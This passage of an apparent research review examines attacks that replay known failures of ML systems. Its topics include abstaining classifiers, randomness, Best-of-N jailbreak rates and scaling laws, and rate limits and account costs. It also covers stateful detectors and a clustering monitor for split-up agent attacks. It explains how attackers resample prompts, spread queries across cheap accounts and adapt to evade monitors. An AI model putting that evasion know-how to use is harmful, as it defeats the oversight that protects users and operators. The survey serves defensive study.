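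The method can also require a lot of data. To get ε down to 5%, a threshold rule needs about 12,000 labelled examples and a batch of the same size. The VC dimension d of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, which is small by current standards, the formula gives about 29 billion labelled examples and a batch just as large. The letter experiment got good results with 56,000 training images, so the formula can greatly overestimate the data needed. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes, any algorithm needs training examples and test inputs in proportion to d/ε².

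The correct rule must also belong to the class and stay the same between training and use. These assumptions are reasonable for telling birds from bicycles, but they fit a chatbot poorly because it can answer the same prompt acceptably in many ways and its developer may change which answers to forbid.

### When the labels are noisy

The theorem assumes that one rule in the class labels every input correctly, which excludes irreducible error. Goldwasser and colleagues considered two ways of relaxing this assumption.

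In the milder case, each training label has some probability below one half of being flipped. The developer can then use many extra examples to work out the correct labels for the original n, and run Rejectron as before. The guarantee still holds, but it measures errors relative to the underlying rule, which can be wrong about individual cases. Suppose 30% of the emails with a certain appearance are spam. The best rule lets all of them through, so a spammer can send spam of this kind forever and none of it will count as an error.

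In the harsher case, the best rule in the class errs on a share η of ordinary inputs and a share η̃ of attacked ones, and these errors can follow any pattern. For some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, no algorithm can then guarantee that errors and wrongful rejections add up to less than √(η/8). With unlimited data, Rejectron, which must know η in advance, keeps errors below 2√(2η) + 2η̃ and rejections of ordinary inputs below 4√(2η). If η and η̃ are equal, these formulas give the following limits.

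| Error rate of the best rule | Errors plus rejections that no algorithm can rule out | Rejectron's limit on errors | Rejectron's limit on rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 44% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.35% | 2.8% | 5.7% |

At 2%, the guarantee is nearly useless. Replay weakens it further because η̃ depends on what the attacker sends. If half the traffic is copies of one input that the best rule gets wrong, η̃ is at least one half and the limit on errors exceeds 100%. The guarantee therefore does not protect against an attacker who replays an irreducible error in large numbers.

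### Queries that arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies queries that arrive one at a time instead of in a batch. Each query is either an ordinary input or one inserted by the attacker, and the learner never finds out which. The learner answers or abstains, then receives the correct label. All wrong answers count against it, but abstentions count only on ordinary inputs.

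The spam filter can abstain whenever a message's score falls between the highest legitimate score and the lowest spam score seen so far. It then never gives a wrong answer, and over T queries it abstains on at most about 2 log T ordinary messages, or about 28 when T is one million. Replaying a message fails because the filter abstains on the first copy, receives its label, and answers the second copy correctly. If the filter had to answer every time, an attacker could keep choosing messages closer to the true threshold and force an enormous number of mistakes.

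This strategy is too cautious for slightly richer classes. If spam can occupy several separate ranges of scores, an unseen range might be almost anywhere, so the learner would hardly ever answer. Goel and colleagues therefore let it make some mistakes and learn from them. For each input, it calculates how much each label would narrow down the rules that still fit the data. If neither label would narrow them much, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more rules, so a mistake eliminates many rules.

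The expected number of mistakes is then at most d² log T, with at most 6d abstentions on ordinary inputs, no matter how many inputs the attacker inserts. For d = 10 and a million queries, the bounds are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions. But the learner has to know the distribution of ordinary inputs in advance.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, removed that requirement for every class with a finite VC dimension, but showed that doing without this knowledge can lead to more wrong answers or wrongful abstentions. For one class with a VC dimension of 1, an attacker can force any learner to average either at least 31 wrong answers or at least 500 wrongful abstentions over a million queries. A learner can reduce one only by risking more of the other. Their general algorithm also assumes that the attacker chooses all the inserted inputs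 beforehand, whereas someone searching for a failure to replay reacts to the model's answers. Against attackers who react, their guarantee covers only some classes, including linear classifiers.

The thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) later extended the online model to noisy labels for threshold rules. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) then allowed arbitrary labels and attackers who react to the learner, for a range of classes that includes some neural networks. Ignoring factors that depend on the class, the learner can keep both its excess mistakes and its wrongful abstentions to around T^(2/3) over T queries, or 10,000 in a million. Excess mistakes are those beyond what the best single rule in hindsight would make. If an input's label is effectively a coin toss, every rule gets about half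 of the copies wrong, so replaying it adds about as many mistakes to that benchmark as to the learner's total. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover irreducible error, as in the batch model.

All these online results depend on someone supplying correct labels. Some versions don't need the label when the learner abstains, but they still need it after every answer. A deployed filter usually gets no labels, only occasional complaints. If its mistake on the first copy goes uncorrected, nothing makes it treat the second one differently.

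### Refusals that fall on other people

In both the batch and online models, abstaining on an attacker's input carries no penalty. That is a fair assumption for a spam filter that can discard the message, but if each abstention goes to a human reviewer, an attacker can overload the reviewers. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) assigns a fixed penalty to every abstention. In its bound, attacks add a loss equal to that penalty multiplied by the attacker's share of the inputs. If half the inputs come from the attacker, the added loss is half the loss from abstaining on everything.

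An attacker can also provoke refusals to hurt other users. Suppose a legitimate newsletter scores 50.00 on the spam filter from the earlier example. A rival who sends 1,000 messages with the same score can make Rejectron abstain on the newsletter too. The theorem limits the total share of ordinary inputs rejected, but the rejections could all fall on the same people. For a service with a million ordinary queries a day, a 5% limit would allow 50,000 refusals a day. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a system may abstain at different rates for different groups, and that wrongly treating an input as suspicious can do as much harm as misclassifying it.

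The limit also covers only inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Like Goodfellow's memorising classifier, the algorithm can't distinguish replay from many people submitting the same genuine photograph. If rules that fit the training data disagree about the photograph, the detector abstains for everyone who submits it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a cluster of rejected inputs can be informative, since a group of rejected lung scans could have drawn attention to COVID-19.

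## Randomness: asking a noisy model the same question again

Randomness in a model's answers makes a known failure less reliable to replay, because its repeatability q falls below 1. But it also makes the model occasionally fail on inputs it usually handles correctly, so someone who keeps resending such an input will eventually get a failure.

Suppose a noisy classifier labels a certain photo correctly with probability p, independently each time. The chance that it labels the photo correctly N times in a row is p^N. With p = 0.99, this is 90% for ten attempts, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. An attacker who needs only one wrong label therefore has a 63% chance of getting it within 100 attempts, even though a developer who tested the photo once would have had a 99% chance of seeing a correct label.

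Suppose two versions of the classifier are tested on 100 such photos. One draws fresh noise for every query, while the other draws its noise once and reuses it, so it always gives the same answer to the same photo. Each version gets about one photo in 100 wrong on a test. After attackers have sent every photo 100 times, about 63 photos have fooled the fresh-noise version at least once, while the fixed version is still wrong about the same single photo.

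Which version is safer depends on what the attacker wants. A forger who needs one particular picture approved should prefer the noisy version. A spammer who doesn't care which message gets through, and wants to send it thousands of times, should prefer the fixed version, where a known failure has q = 1 instead of 0.01. Real noisy models are less favourable to the defender than this example, because some inputs fail much more often than others, and Goodfellow's 50% bound applies once the most likely label for any one of them is wrong.

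### The Nag Factor

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies the forger's kind of attack. The attacker resends one input unchanged, sees only the returned label, and needs the model to make one mistake. The paper calls this attack's advantage the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

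The researchers tested the idea on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to several copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through the underlying classifier and grouped the results into sets of n. They treated each set as one prediction and calculated how often the predictions for each image were wrong. For comparison, they reset the random seed before every prediction, so the classifier always used the same noise and was either always right or always wrong about an image.

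The fixed version's accuracy stayed level however many attempts the attacker had. The randomised version's accuracy fell as the attempts rose, for every number of copies tested, including the 100 that the inventors of smoothing used. The test images were unaltered, so these were natural failures, produced just by asking again.

Using more copies helps because a larger vote varies less. Suppose there are two labels and the classifier gets 60% of a photo's noisy copies right. A majority vote of 101 copies is then correct about 98% of the time, but sending the photo 100 times produces at least one error 87% of the time. If the classifier gets 80% of the copies right, the vote is almost never wrong. The Nag Factor therefore mostly affects borderline images.

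The fixed version is at least as safe on average, but Lucas and colleagues go a little too far when they say this is guaranteed for any given image. A photo with p = 0.99 has a 1% chance of drawing noise that makes the fixed version permanently wrong about it.

They also tested whether the randomness helped. They made a fixed-noise version of each of three randomised defences, then attacked both the random and fixed versions with altered images, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model. Smoothing was equally robust with random or fixed noise once the vote used about five copies. The second defence adds noise to an image and then cleans it up using a learned model of what real images look like. Its random and fixed versions behaved almost identically.

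The third defence, DiffPure, cleans images with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and three patterns were as good as fresh noise. The researchers concluded that the robustness of all three defences comes mainly from the voting and cleaning. That is only partly true for DiffPure, since fixing the noise reduced its robustness by about a quarter. But the result with three patterns suggests a compromise. A model that cycles through them gives an attacker at most three different answers per image, however often the attacker asks.

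Fixing the noise also invalidates the certified guarantee that smoothing provides, because the proof assumes fresh noise. In theory, an attacker who knows the fixed noise could tailor an image to it, but this made essentially no difference in the experiments once the vote used five or more copies.

### Where noise does help

Randomness has worked better against attackers who search step by step. Such an attacker makes a small change to an image, checks whether the model's output has moved towards a mistake, keeps the change if it has, and tries another. Each change moves the output only slightly, so a little noise can hide the effect. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a defence that adds noise inside the network, so that the attacker keeps some unhelpful changes and rejects some helpful ones. *On the Effectiveness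 of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box* (2021) reports that adding noise to the input, which takes one line of code, neutralised most such attacks. The researchers tested this defence against eight of them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and accuracy on ordinary images barely changed.

An attacker can average out the noise by sending each query many times, but reducing the noise tenfold takes about 100 times as many queries. Attackers with full knowledge of the model have an easier option. Lucas and colleagues describe an early defence that applied random transformations to each image. Later researchers overcame it by applying the same transformations while building their attack images.

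This kind of noise does very little against replay. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) requires the noise to be too small to significantly change the model's predictions, since legitimate users need correct answers. Noise that small also leaves confident mistakes in place, so their q stays close to 1. The noise does make new failures harder to construct through the public interface, but an attacker can avoid that difficulty by trying ordinary photos or by searching on a private copy of the model.

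### How often a jailbreak works twice

Chatbot output is usually random by default, whereas an image classifier's output is random only if someone makes it so. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software around it picks one by chance. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable word, and at 1 it follows the model's own probabilities. Answers can vary slightly even at 0 because rounding errors depend on how the computation is carried out.

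Randomness can change whether a model refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four open models. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the outcome changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, for example from a refusal to a partial answer. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of requests had mixed outcomes across the five seeds, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of these changes came from the AI judge that labelled the answers.

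The answers varied most on requests where the rule is unclear. On 89% of the requests involving copyright, Llama 3.1 8B gave its most common type of answer fewer than 16 times out of 20. This happened on none of the requests about self-harm, though there were only 15 of those.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured repeatability directly. Its method makes random changes to a forbidden request, such as to its capitalisation, and sends new versions until one works. With up to 10,000 versions per request, it succeeded on 78% of 159 requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% of those to GPT-4o, two leading models of 2024. Sending Claude each request once, unchanged, worked for 0.6% of them.

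The researchers then sent each successful prompt 100 more times. At temperature 1, text prompts worked again 30% of the time, image prompts 25% and audio prompts 15%. The average for text ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most prompts either kept working or kept failing, and each model's average was the same or slightly higher. Claude's, for example, was 52%.

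A q of 30% gives the defender little protection unless the operator blocks repeated attempts. Ten resends all fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, so at least one works about 97% of the time. The first success takes 3.3 tries on average.

The 97% applies to a single prompt with a q of 30%. The figure can be much lower for a collection of prompts whose q averages 30%, as these invented collections show.

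| Prompts in the collection | Average q | Chance that ten resends of a random prompt succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| All have a q of 30% | 30% | 97% |
| Half have a q of 55%, half 5% | 30% | 70% |
| 30% always work, 70% never do | 30% | 30% |

A model at temperature 0 is close to the last row. This is less reassuring when people share jailbreaks, because they can test each prompt several times and pass on only the reliable ones. In *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), prompts that had worked ten times in a row had a success rate 12 to 30 percentage points higher in a strict later test than prompts that had worked once.

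Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't stop attackers from searching for a first success either, because they can add their own randomness by varying the prompt. When Hughes and colleagues repeated their text attack at temperature 0, its success rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. At temperature 1, 500 varied prompts succeeded on 56% of the requests to GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for resending the original prompt 500 times. Removing the model's randomness, as Lucas and colleagues recommend for classifiers, would therefore stop attacks that resend the same prompt, but attacks that vary the prompt would keep most of their effectiveness.

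Safety checks can be random too. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a defence that only makes each attempt less reliable barely slows an attacker who needs one success. They also found that if a check's verdict is sampled, the attacker can resample the verdict as well as the model's answer.

### Predicting 10,000 attempts from 100

A developer may be able to afford 100 test attempts per request while an attacker makes 10,000, so researchers have looked for a formula that connects the two. Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law,

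−log(S) ≈ a · N^(−b)

where S is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Once S is high, this means that every tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of requests still holding out by the same number. Using the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

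The power law was puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt on a single request should shrink exponentially. If each attempt works with probability s, the chance that all N fail is (1 − s)^N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential decline for individual requests and explained the slower overall decline by the mix of easy and hard requests. For example, an attempt might work 10% of the time on one request, 1% on another and 0.1% on a third.

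| Attempts per request | Average chance that a request still holds out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.002% |

The attack succeeds on easy requests almost at once, while harder ones keep the average up until it succeeds on them too. With enough very hard requests, the average declines as a power law. Llama 3 8B had no requests that hard, since the attack succeeded on every request within its budget, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

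*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a forecasting method. It assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts is then approximately the share that had not succeeded after n attempts, multiplied by (n/N)^α. The exponent α is small when many requests are very unlikely to succeed. If half the requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 20% will not have succeeded after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

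Two later papers disagree about how failures increase with more attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found power-law growth when nobody adds adversarial text to the request, but exponential growth when an attacker adds text strong enough to overcome the model's training. Their explanation is that strong attacks give even the safest request some minimum chance of failure, so no request is hard enough to slow the growth. They saw exponential growth in a small Llama model, but a stronger GPT model still followed the power law under attack.

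*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there is no fixed power law and that the curve ends in an exponential decline because too few requests were tested. Once only the hardest request in a dataset is left, the curve has to follow that request's exponential decline, as the last two rows of the table above do. In random subsets drawn from 400 test requests, the exponential decline began later when the subset was larger, as this explanation predicts. Before the exponential decline began, the exponent rose steadily with the number of attempts, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000.

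### Varying the prompt or resending it

Biroli's model is also the first to budget separately for varying a prompt and resending it. An attacker writes N variants of a request and sends each one M times. If a variant has repeatability q, all M copies fail with probability (1 − q)^M. The average of this probability over the possible variants, raised to the power N, is the chance that every copy of every variant fails. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one copy succeeds, and averaging this chance over all requests gives the overall success rate.

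The two budgets can produce very different success rates. Suppose one variant in ten has a q of 30% and the others never work. Sending ten different variants once each succeeds 26% of the time, but sending one variant ten times succeeds only 10% of the time, because the attacker has probably picked a useless one. If every variant had a q of 3%, both approaches would succeed 26% of the time.

To describe how q varies in real models, Biroli borrows from the physics of particles escaping over barriers:

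q = e^(−α − η/T)

Here α (unrelated to the exponent above) is the request's resistance, η is an extra resistance that varies by variant, and T is the temperature. Lowering the temperature makes most variants less likely to work, but has little effect on a variant with almost no extra resistance.

The model uses five numbers for each language model: the average and spread of the two kinds of resistance across requests, and the correlation between them. Biroli fitted these using up to 100 variants per request and predicted the share of requests that would survive as many as 10,000 variants. The predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, whereas Feng and colleagues' method was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. The fitted values imply that the first few resends of a variant help about as much as new variants. Later resends help less, because a variant that has failed many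 times probably has a low q.

These results come from open models with three to nine billion parameters, so the dispute about the curve remains open for the largest models. Most of the variants were made by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a chatbot's customers can't do, although a check with altered characters gave similar patterns. The dispute matters mainly for the hardest requests, since success keeps rising on all of the proposed curves well beyond the number of attempts a developer would normally test.

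Training can lower an attacker's success rate at any number of attempts. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that cut the success rate of Best-of-N attacks at 7,200 attempts from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B. An existing method did slightly better on the Gemma model, cutting the rate to 8%.

### Who decides that an attempt worked

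Nearly all of these figures depend on an automatic judge, and repeated sampling magnifies the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag at least one in a set of 100 harmless answers 63% of the time. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand for this reason. Biroli ran two judges on the same answers, and the first flagged 4.4% as unsafe while the second flagged 0.3%. In a blind check of answers from one model, people agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The curves had similar shapes under both judges, but the absolute success rates can't be read as rates of real harm.

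A judge can also give different verdicts on the same output. When Monteuuis and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if a judge called it harmful ten times out of ten, success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from the judge's randomness and is little evidence about q. They nonetheless present it as evidence that published jailbreaks are unreliable.

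Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge can matter. They gave each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times, with the original wording and a common default temperature of 0.8. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A trained classifier found at least one for 80% of the requests, and a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing did so for 50%. Many of the answers that merely avoided refusal phrases were incoherent.

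One of the researchers also read the answers and, using an informal standard, put the figure at about 42%. When the model had answered each of the same requests only once, none of the three judges had found any successes.

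## Rate limits and monitoring of accounts

A rate limit is the simplest way to give attackers fewer attempts. Most people who use a spam filter or an image detector need few queries, while someone searching for a failure needs about 1/r queries. On an account limited to 50 queries a day, a Best-of-N attack with 10,000 versions of a request would take 200 days.

A cap also gives the changing models that Goodfellow proposed more time to change. These models may get worse at their ordinary work if they change too quickly.

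### A cap of 50 queries a day

Suppose a filter errs on a fraction r of the inputs an attacker tries, and each account may send c queries a day. An attacker with A accounts takes 1/(rcA) days on average to find a failure, and the chance of finding at least one within D days is 1 − (1 − r)^(cAD). If r is one in 10,000 and c is 50, an attacker with one account takes 200 days on average.

| Accounts | Average time to first failure | Chance of a failure within a week | Price of the accounts |
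|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 days | 3% | $0.26 |
| 10 | 20 days | 30% | $2.60 |
| 100 | 2 days | 97% | $26 |
| 1,000 | 5 hours | almost 100% | $260 |

Many platforms text a code to each new user to check that the account has a real phone number. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for customers, at an average price of $0.26 per account in the US, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. That figure covers online platforms in general, so accounts with an AI service may cost more, especially if the service asks for a payment card.

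If the developer replaced the model every week and no failure carried over to the new model, the cap would stop most attackers who have one account but very few who have 100. A cap of five queries a day would raise the price of a two-day search from $26 to $260, but it would also apply to every legitimate user.

Making accounts more expensive doesn't have that drawback. In Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, a verification cost $4.93, so 100 accounts would cost $493, compared with $10 in the UK. Some verifications also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. At 21%, an attacker would need about 476 verifications to get 100 working accounts, which would still cost only $124.

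AI companies do face attackers with this many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. The companies wanted Claude's answers to train their own models, but they could have used the same accounts to search for failures. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. If each account sent 50 queries a day, such a network could send a million a day and would find the one-in-10,000 failure in about 15 minutes.

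Many rate limits are also far too loose to hinder a search, because they are meant to protect the servers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) mentions that Google's image recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. An attacker could have sent 10,000 queries in under six minutes for $15.

A cap on queries does least against an attacker who searches for failures on a different model. In one test by Chen and colleagues, images altered to fool one classifier also fooled a second one 74% of the time. An attacker who had prepared the images on the first classifier would need only one or two queries to the second. The two classifiers were trained on the same photographs, which helps the attacker, but different models often share natural failures too.

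A cap also doesn't stop a thousand people from each sending one copy of a known failure, but it does limit someone who needs to send many copies. Under the cap in the example, a spammer with 100 accounts and a message that gets past the filter could send at most 5,000 copies a day.

### Banning accounts that send near-copies

A rate limit applies equally to a user who uploads 50 holiday photos and one who uploads 50 versions of a single photo. Chen and colleagues proposed looking at the queries themselves, because attackers who search step by step send a long series of nearly identical images, and few ordinary users would do that.

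Their detector keeps a history for each account and works as follows:

1. A neural network called a similarity encoder turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar lists to an image and to rotated, cropped or brightened copies of it.
2. The detector compares the new list with the lists from the account's earlier queries and finds the 50 closest.
3. If the average distance to those 50 is below a threshold, the detector flags the query and the provider bans the account. The provider can wait for a random number of further queries first, so that the attacker can't tell which one caused the ban.

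The choice of 50 neighbours is a compromise. Using more lets the defender set a wider threshold without flagging more ordinary images, but the benefit levels off at around 50. A larger number would also let every new account make more queries before the detector has enough history to flag anything.

The researchers chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training photos if they all arrived as queries. This false positive rate is low for research on attack detection, where some papers had accepted about 5%. But a single flag leads to a ban. If the rate stayed at 0.1% per query, a user who sent 1,000 ordinary images would have a 63% chance of losing the account. The risk would be lower for someone with a short, varied history, which contains fewer close neighbours. It would be much higher for someone who submits stills from a security camera, an example from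 *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). Chen and colleagues concede that a real service may need a lower rate.

The detector's strength was measured by how many accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding once. To succeed, the attacker had to alter a particular image only slightly and make the classifier give it a particular wrong label.

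| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts lost | Queries per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the boundary between two labels | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| Estimating which changes help most | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| The second method, adapted to the detector | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |

The last column, derived from the other figures, shows that the unmodified attacks lost each account almost as soon as it had made the 50 queries the detector needs. The best adapted attack disguised its queries and got nearly three times as much use out of each account.

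Whether 97 accounts are a serious obstacle depends on their price. Chen and colleagues estimated that their detector would raise the cost of a successful attack from $20 to about $1,500. That estimate assumes the attacker avoids each of the 97 bans by sending 10,000 unrelated queries to push the suspicious ones out of the stored history. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the unrelated queries would cost $1,455. An attacker who doesn't mind being banned could instead buy 97 accounts for about $25 at the Cambridge price and spend $20 on the attack queries, so the detector would only slightly more than double the cost of the attack.

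*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) cites a similar defence against people who copy a model by querying it. The defence could force them to create up to 65 accounts, which would cost about $17 at the same price.

As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the detector also does nothing against the test set attack, because the attacker's pictures needn't resemble one another. Their classifier had an accuracy of 92%, so an attacker would need about 13 pictures, on average, to find one it misclassifies.

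They proposed combining the detector with adversarial training to cover attacks prepared on another model. This cut the success rate of those attacks from 74% to 14%, about the same as the classifier's error rate on ordinary photos. But the training had raised that error rate from 7.8% to 14.6%, so finding a natural failure would take about seven photos on average instead of 13.

The detector limits how often one account can replay a failure. Copies of the same image are as similar as two queries can be, so an account could send around 50 of them before losing access. If many people share the image and each sends it once, each account's history contains only one copy, so the detector flags none of them.

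### One history for all users

The obvious remedy is to compare queries across all accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises the detector of Chen and colleagues as vulnerable to attackers who use many accounts, and proposes a shared table of image fingerprints. When a new image is too similar to an earlier one, the system refuses to classify it. It doesn't ban anyone, since the two images may come from different people.

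This resembles Goodfellow's memorising classifier, except that it looks for approximate matches instead of exact ones. It has the same drawback for people who submit the same genuine photograph.

Blacklight's designers reported that none of the attacks they tried in early tests succeeded. They planned to empty the table once a day, and estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish the fastest attack.

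Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then tested Blacklight and three other defences, including the original detector, against attacks adapted to them. Unadapted attacks had succeeded close to 0% of the time against the best defence, but the adapted attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four, on several sets of images and with a practical number of queries. The researchers modified the defences in several ways, but the attacks still succeeded most of the time. They compare this to earlier defences against attackers with full access to a model, many of which had seemed strong only because nobody had designed an attack for them.

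Attackers can exploit a loose definition of similarity, and a strict one harms ordinary users. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that any defence which compares queries one pair at a time has this problem, because harmless queries are sometimes similar by chance. Another method counts how many of an account's queries lie close to the boundary between two labels, where small alterations can change the answer. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* objects that by the time an attacker sends such queries, the attack has probably almost succeeded.

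A shared history may still work against replay despite these results. The adapted attacks were used to search for new failures, and their queries had to be different enough to avoid a match. Someone who only wants to resend a known image can't change it as freely, since changing it too much may stop it from working.

### Grouping conversations by meaning

Text is harder to monitor than images. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that people can reword a request freely, so a monitor has to compare meanings. Ordinary chatbot users also send similar requests all the time, whereas long series of near-identical images come mostly from attackers. A text monitor therefore has to find groups of similar requests and then judge whether each group is harmful.

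Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does both, though for a problem other than replay. An attacker can split a harmful task, such as breaking into a computer system, into small pieces and give each piece to an AI agent on a different account. Each conversation then looks harmless, so a monitor that reads them one at a time has little reason to flag any of them.

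Their monitor handles each new request in these steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares the list with the average list of each existing group of requests. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
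4. The group stores the request and its score, discarding duplicates.
5. If the request's own score is high, or its group has collected enough suspicious requests from other sessions, a second language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to allow or refuse the new request. Otherwise the monitor allows it.

Several mildly suspicious requests can add up in this way. Suppose, using invented thresholds, that the second model reviews a group when it has four requests that score at least 0.4 each and at least 2 in total. If four accounts each send a request that scores 0.5, no single request would justify a refusal, but together they reach the total, and the second model reads all four. It is instructed to treat a pattern across sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

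The method is fast enough for live traffic because the monitor compares each request with the group averages. With a million stored conversations in 10,000 groups, for example, it makes 10,000 comparisons for each request instead of a million.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by hiding split-up hacking tasks among ordinary conversations with coding agents and web assistants. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of the harmful requests in it, and compared the results with those of a standard monitor that judges each conversation separately.

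| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Grouping | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Grouping | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 | Grouping | 85% | 4.3% |

The grouping monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. With 100 ordinary conversations for each harmful one, its slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the standard monitor, though 25 steps may still be enough to do damage. Missed attacks were counted at their full length, so these step counts partly reflect how many attacks each monitor caught.

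For about 99% of requests, the grouping monitor was nearly as fast as the standard one, because the second model rarely had to read anything.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, because its comparisons use different false positive rates, but both monitors did worse when attacks were rarer. Real services have far more than 100 ordinary conversations for each attack. Even at 100 to one, a 4.3% false positive rate would wrongly interrupt more than four conversations for every attack. The rate might be higher for people who do legitimate security work, since their requests look more like attacks than ordinary programming requests do.

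### Jailbreaks that turn up on several accounts

For two months, six people attacked successive versions of the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked, making more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. Some used standard jailbreaks instead of splitting up the task. The monitor caught many of these too, because the attackers kept reusing variants of the same jailbreak after switching to a new ID. This finding was unplanned, but it is the one most relevant to replay.

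The monitor flagged jailbreaks more often when it had stored more related activity from other sessions. More text within the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand words. The exercise also showed that related requests could end up in neighbouring groups, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests led to wrongful refusals when they stayed in a group too long. The researchers changed the monitor to reduce both problems.

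This evidence concerns one person who develops a jailbreak on several accounts. It is reasonable to guess that the monitor would also catch a jailbreak that strangers copy from one another, but Brown and colleagues didn't test this. The design could even make such copying harder to catch, because each group discards duplicates, apparently to prevent one repeated request from causing false alarms. If a thousand people paste exactly the same text, the group may store it only once, and the copies would add no evidence. An operator who wanted to catch replay could count the duplicates instead, at the risk of flagging a harmless prompt that has become popular.

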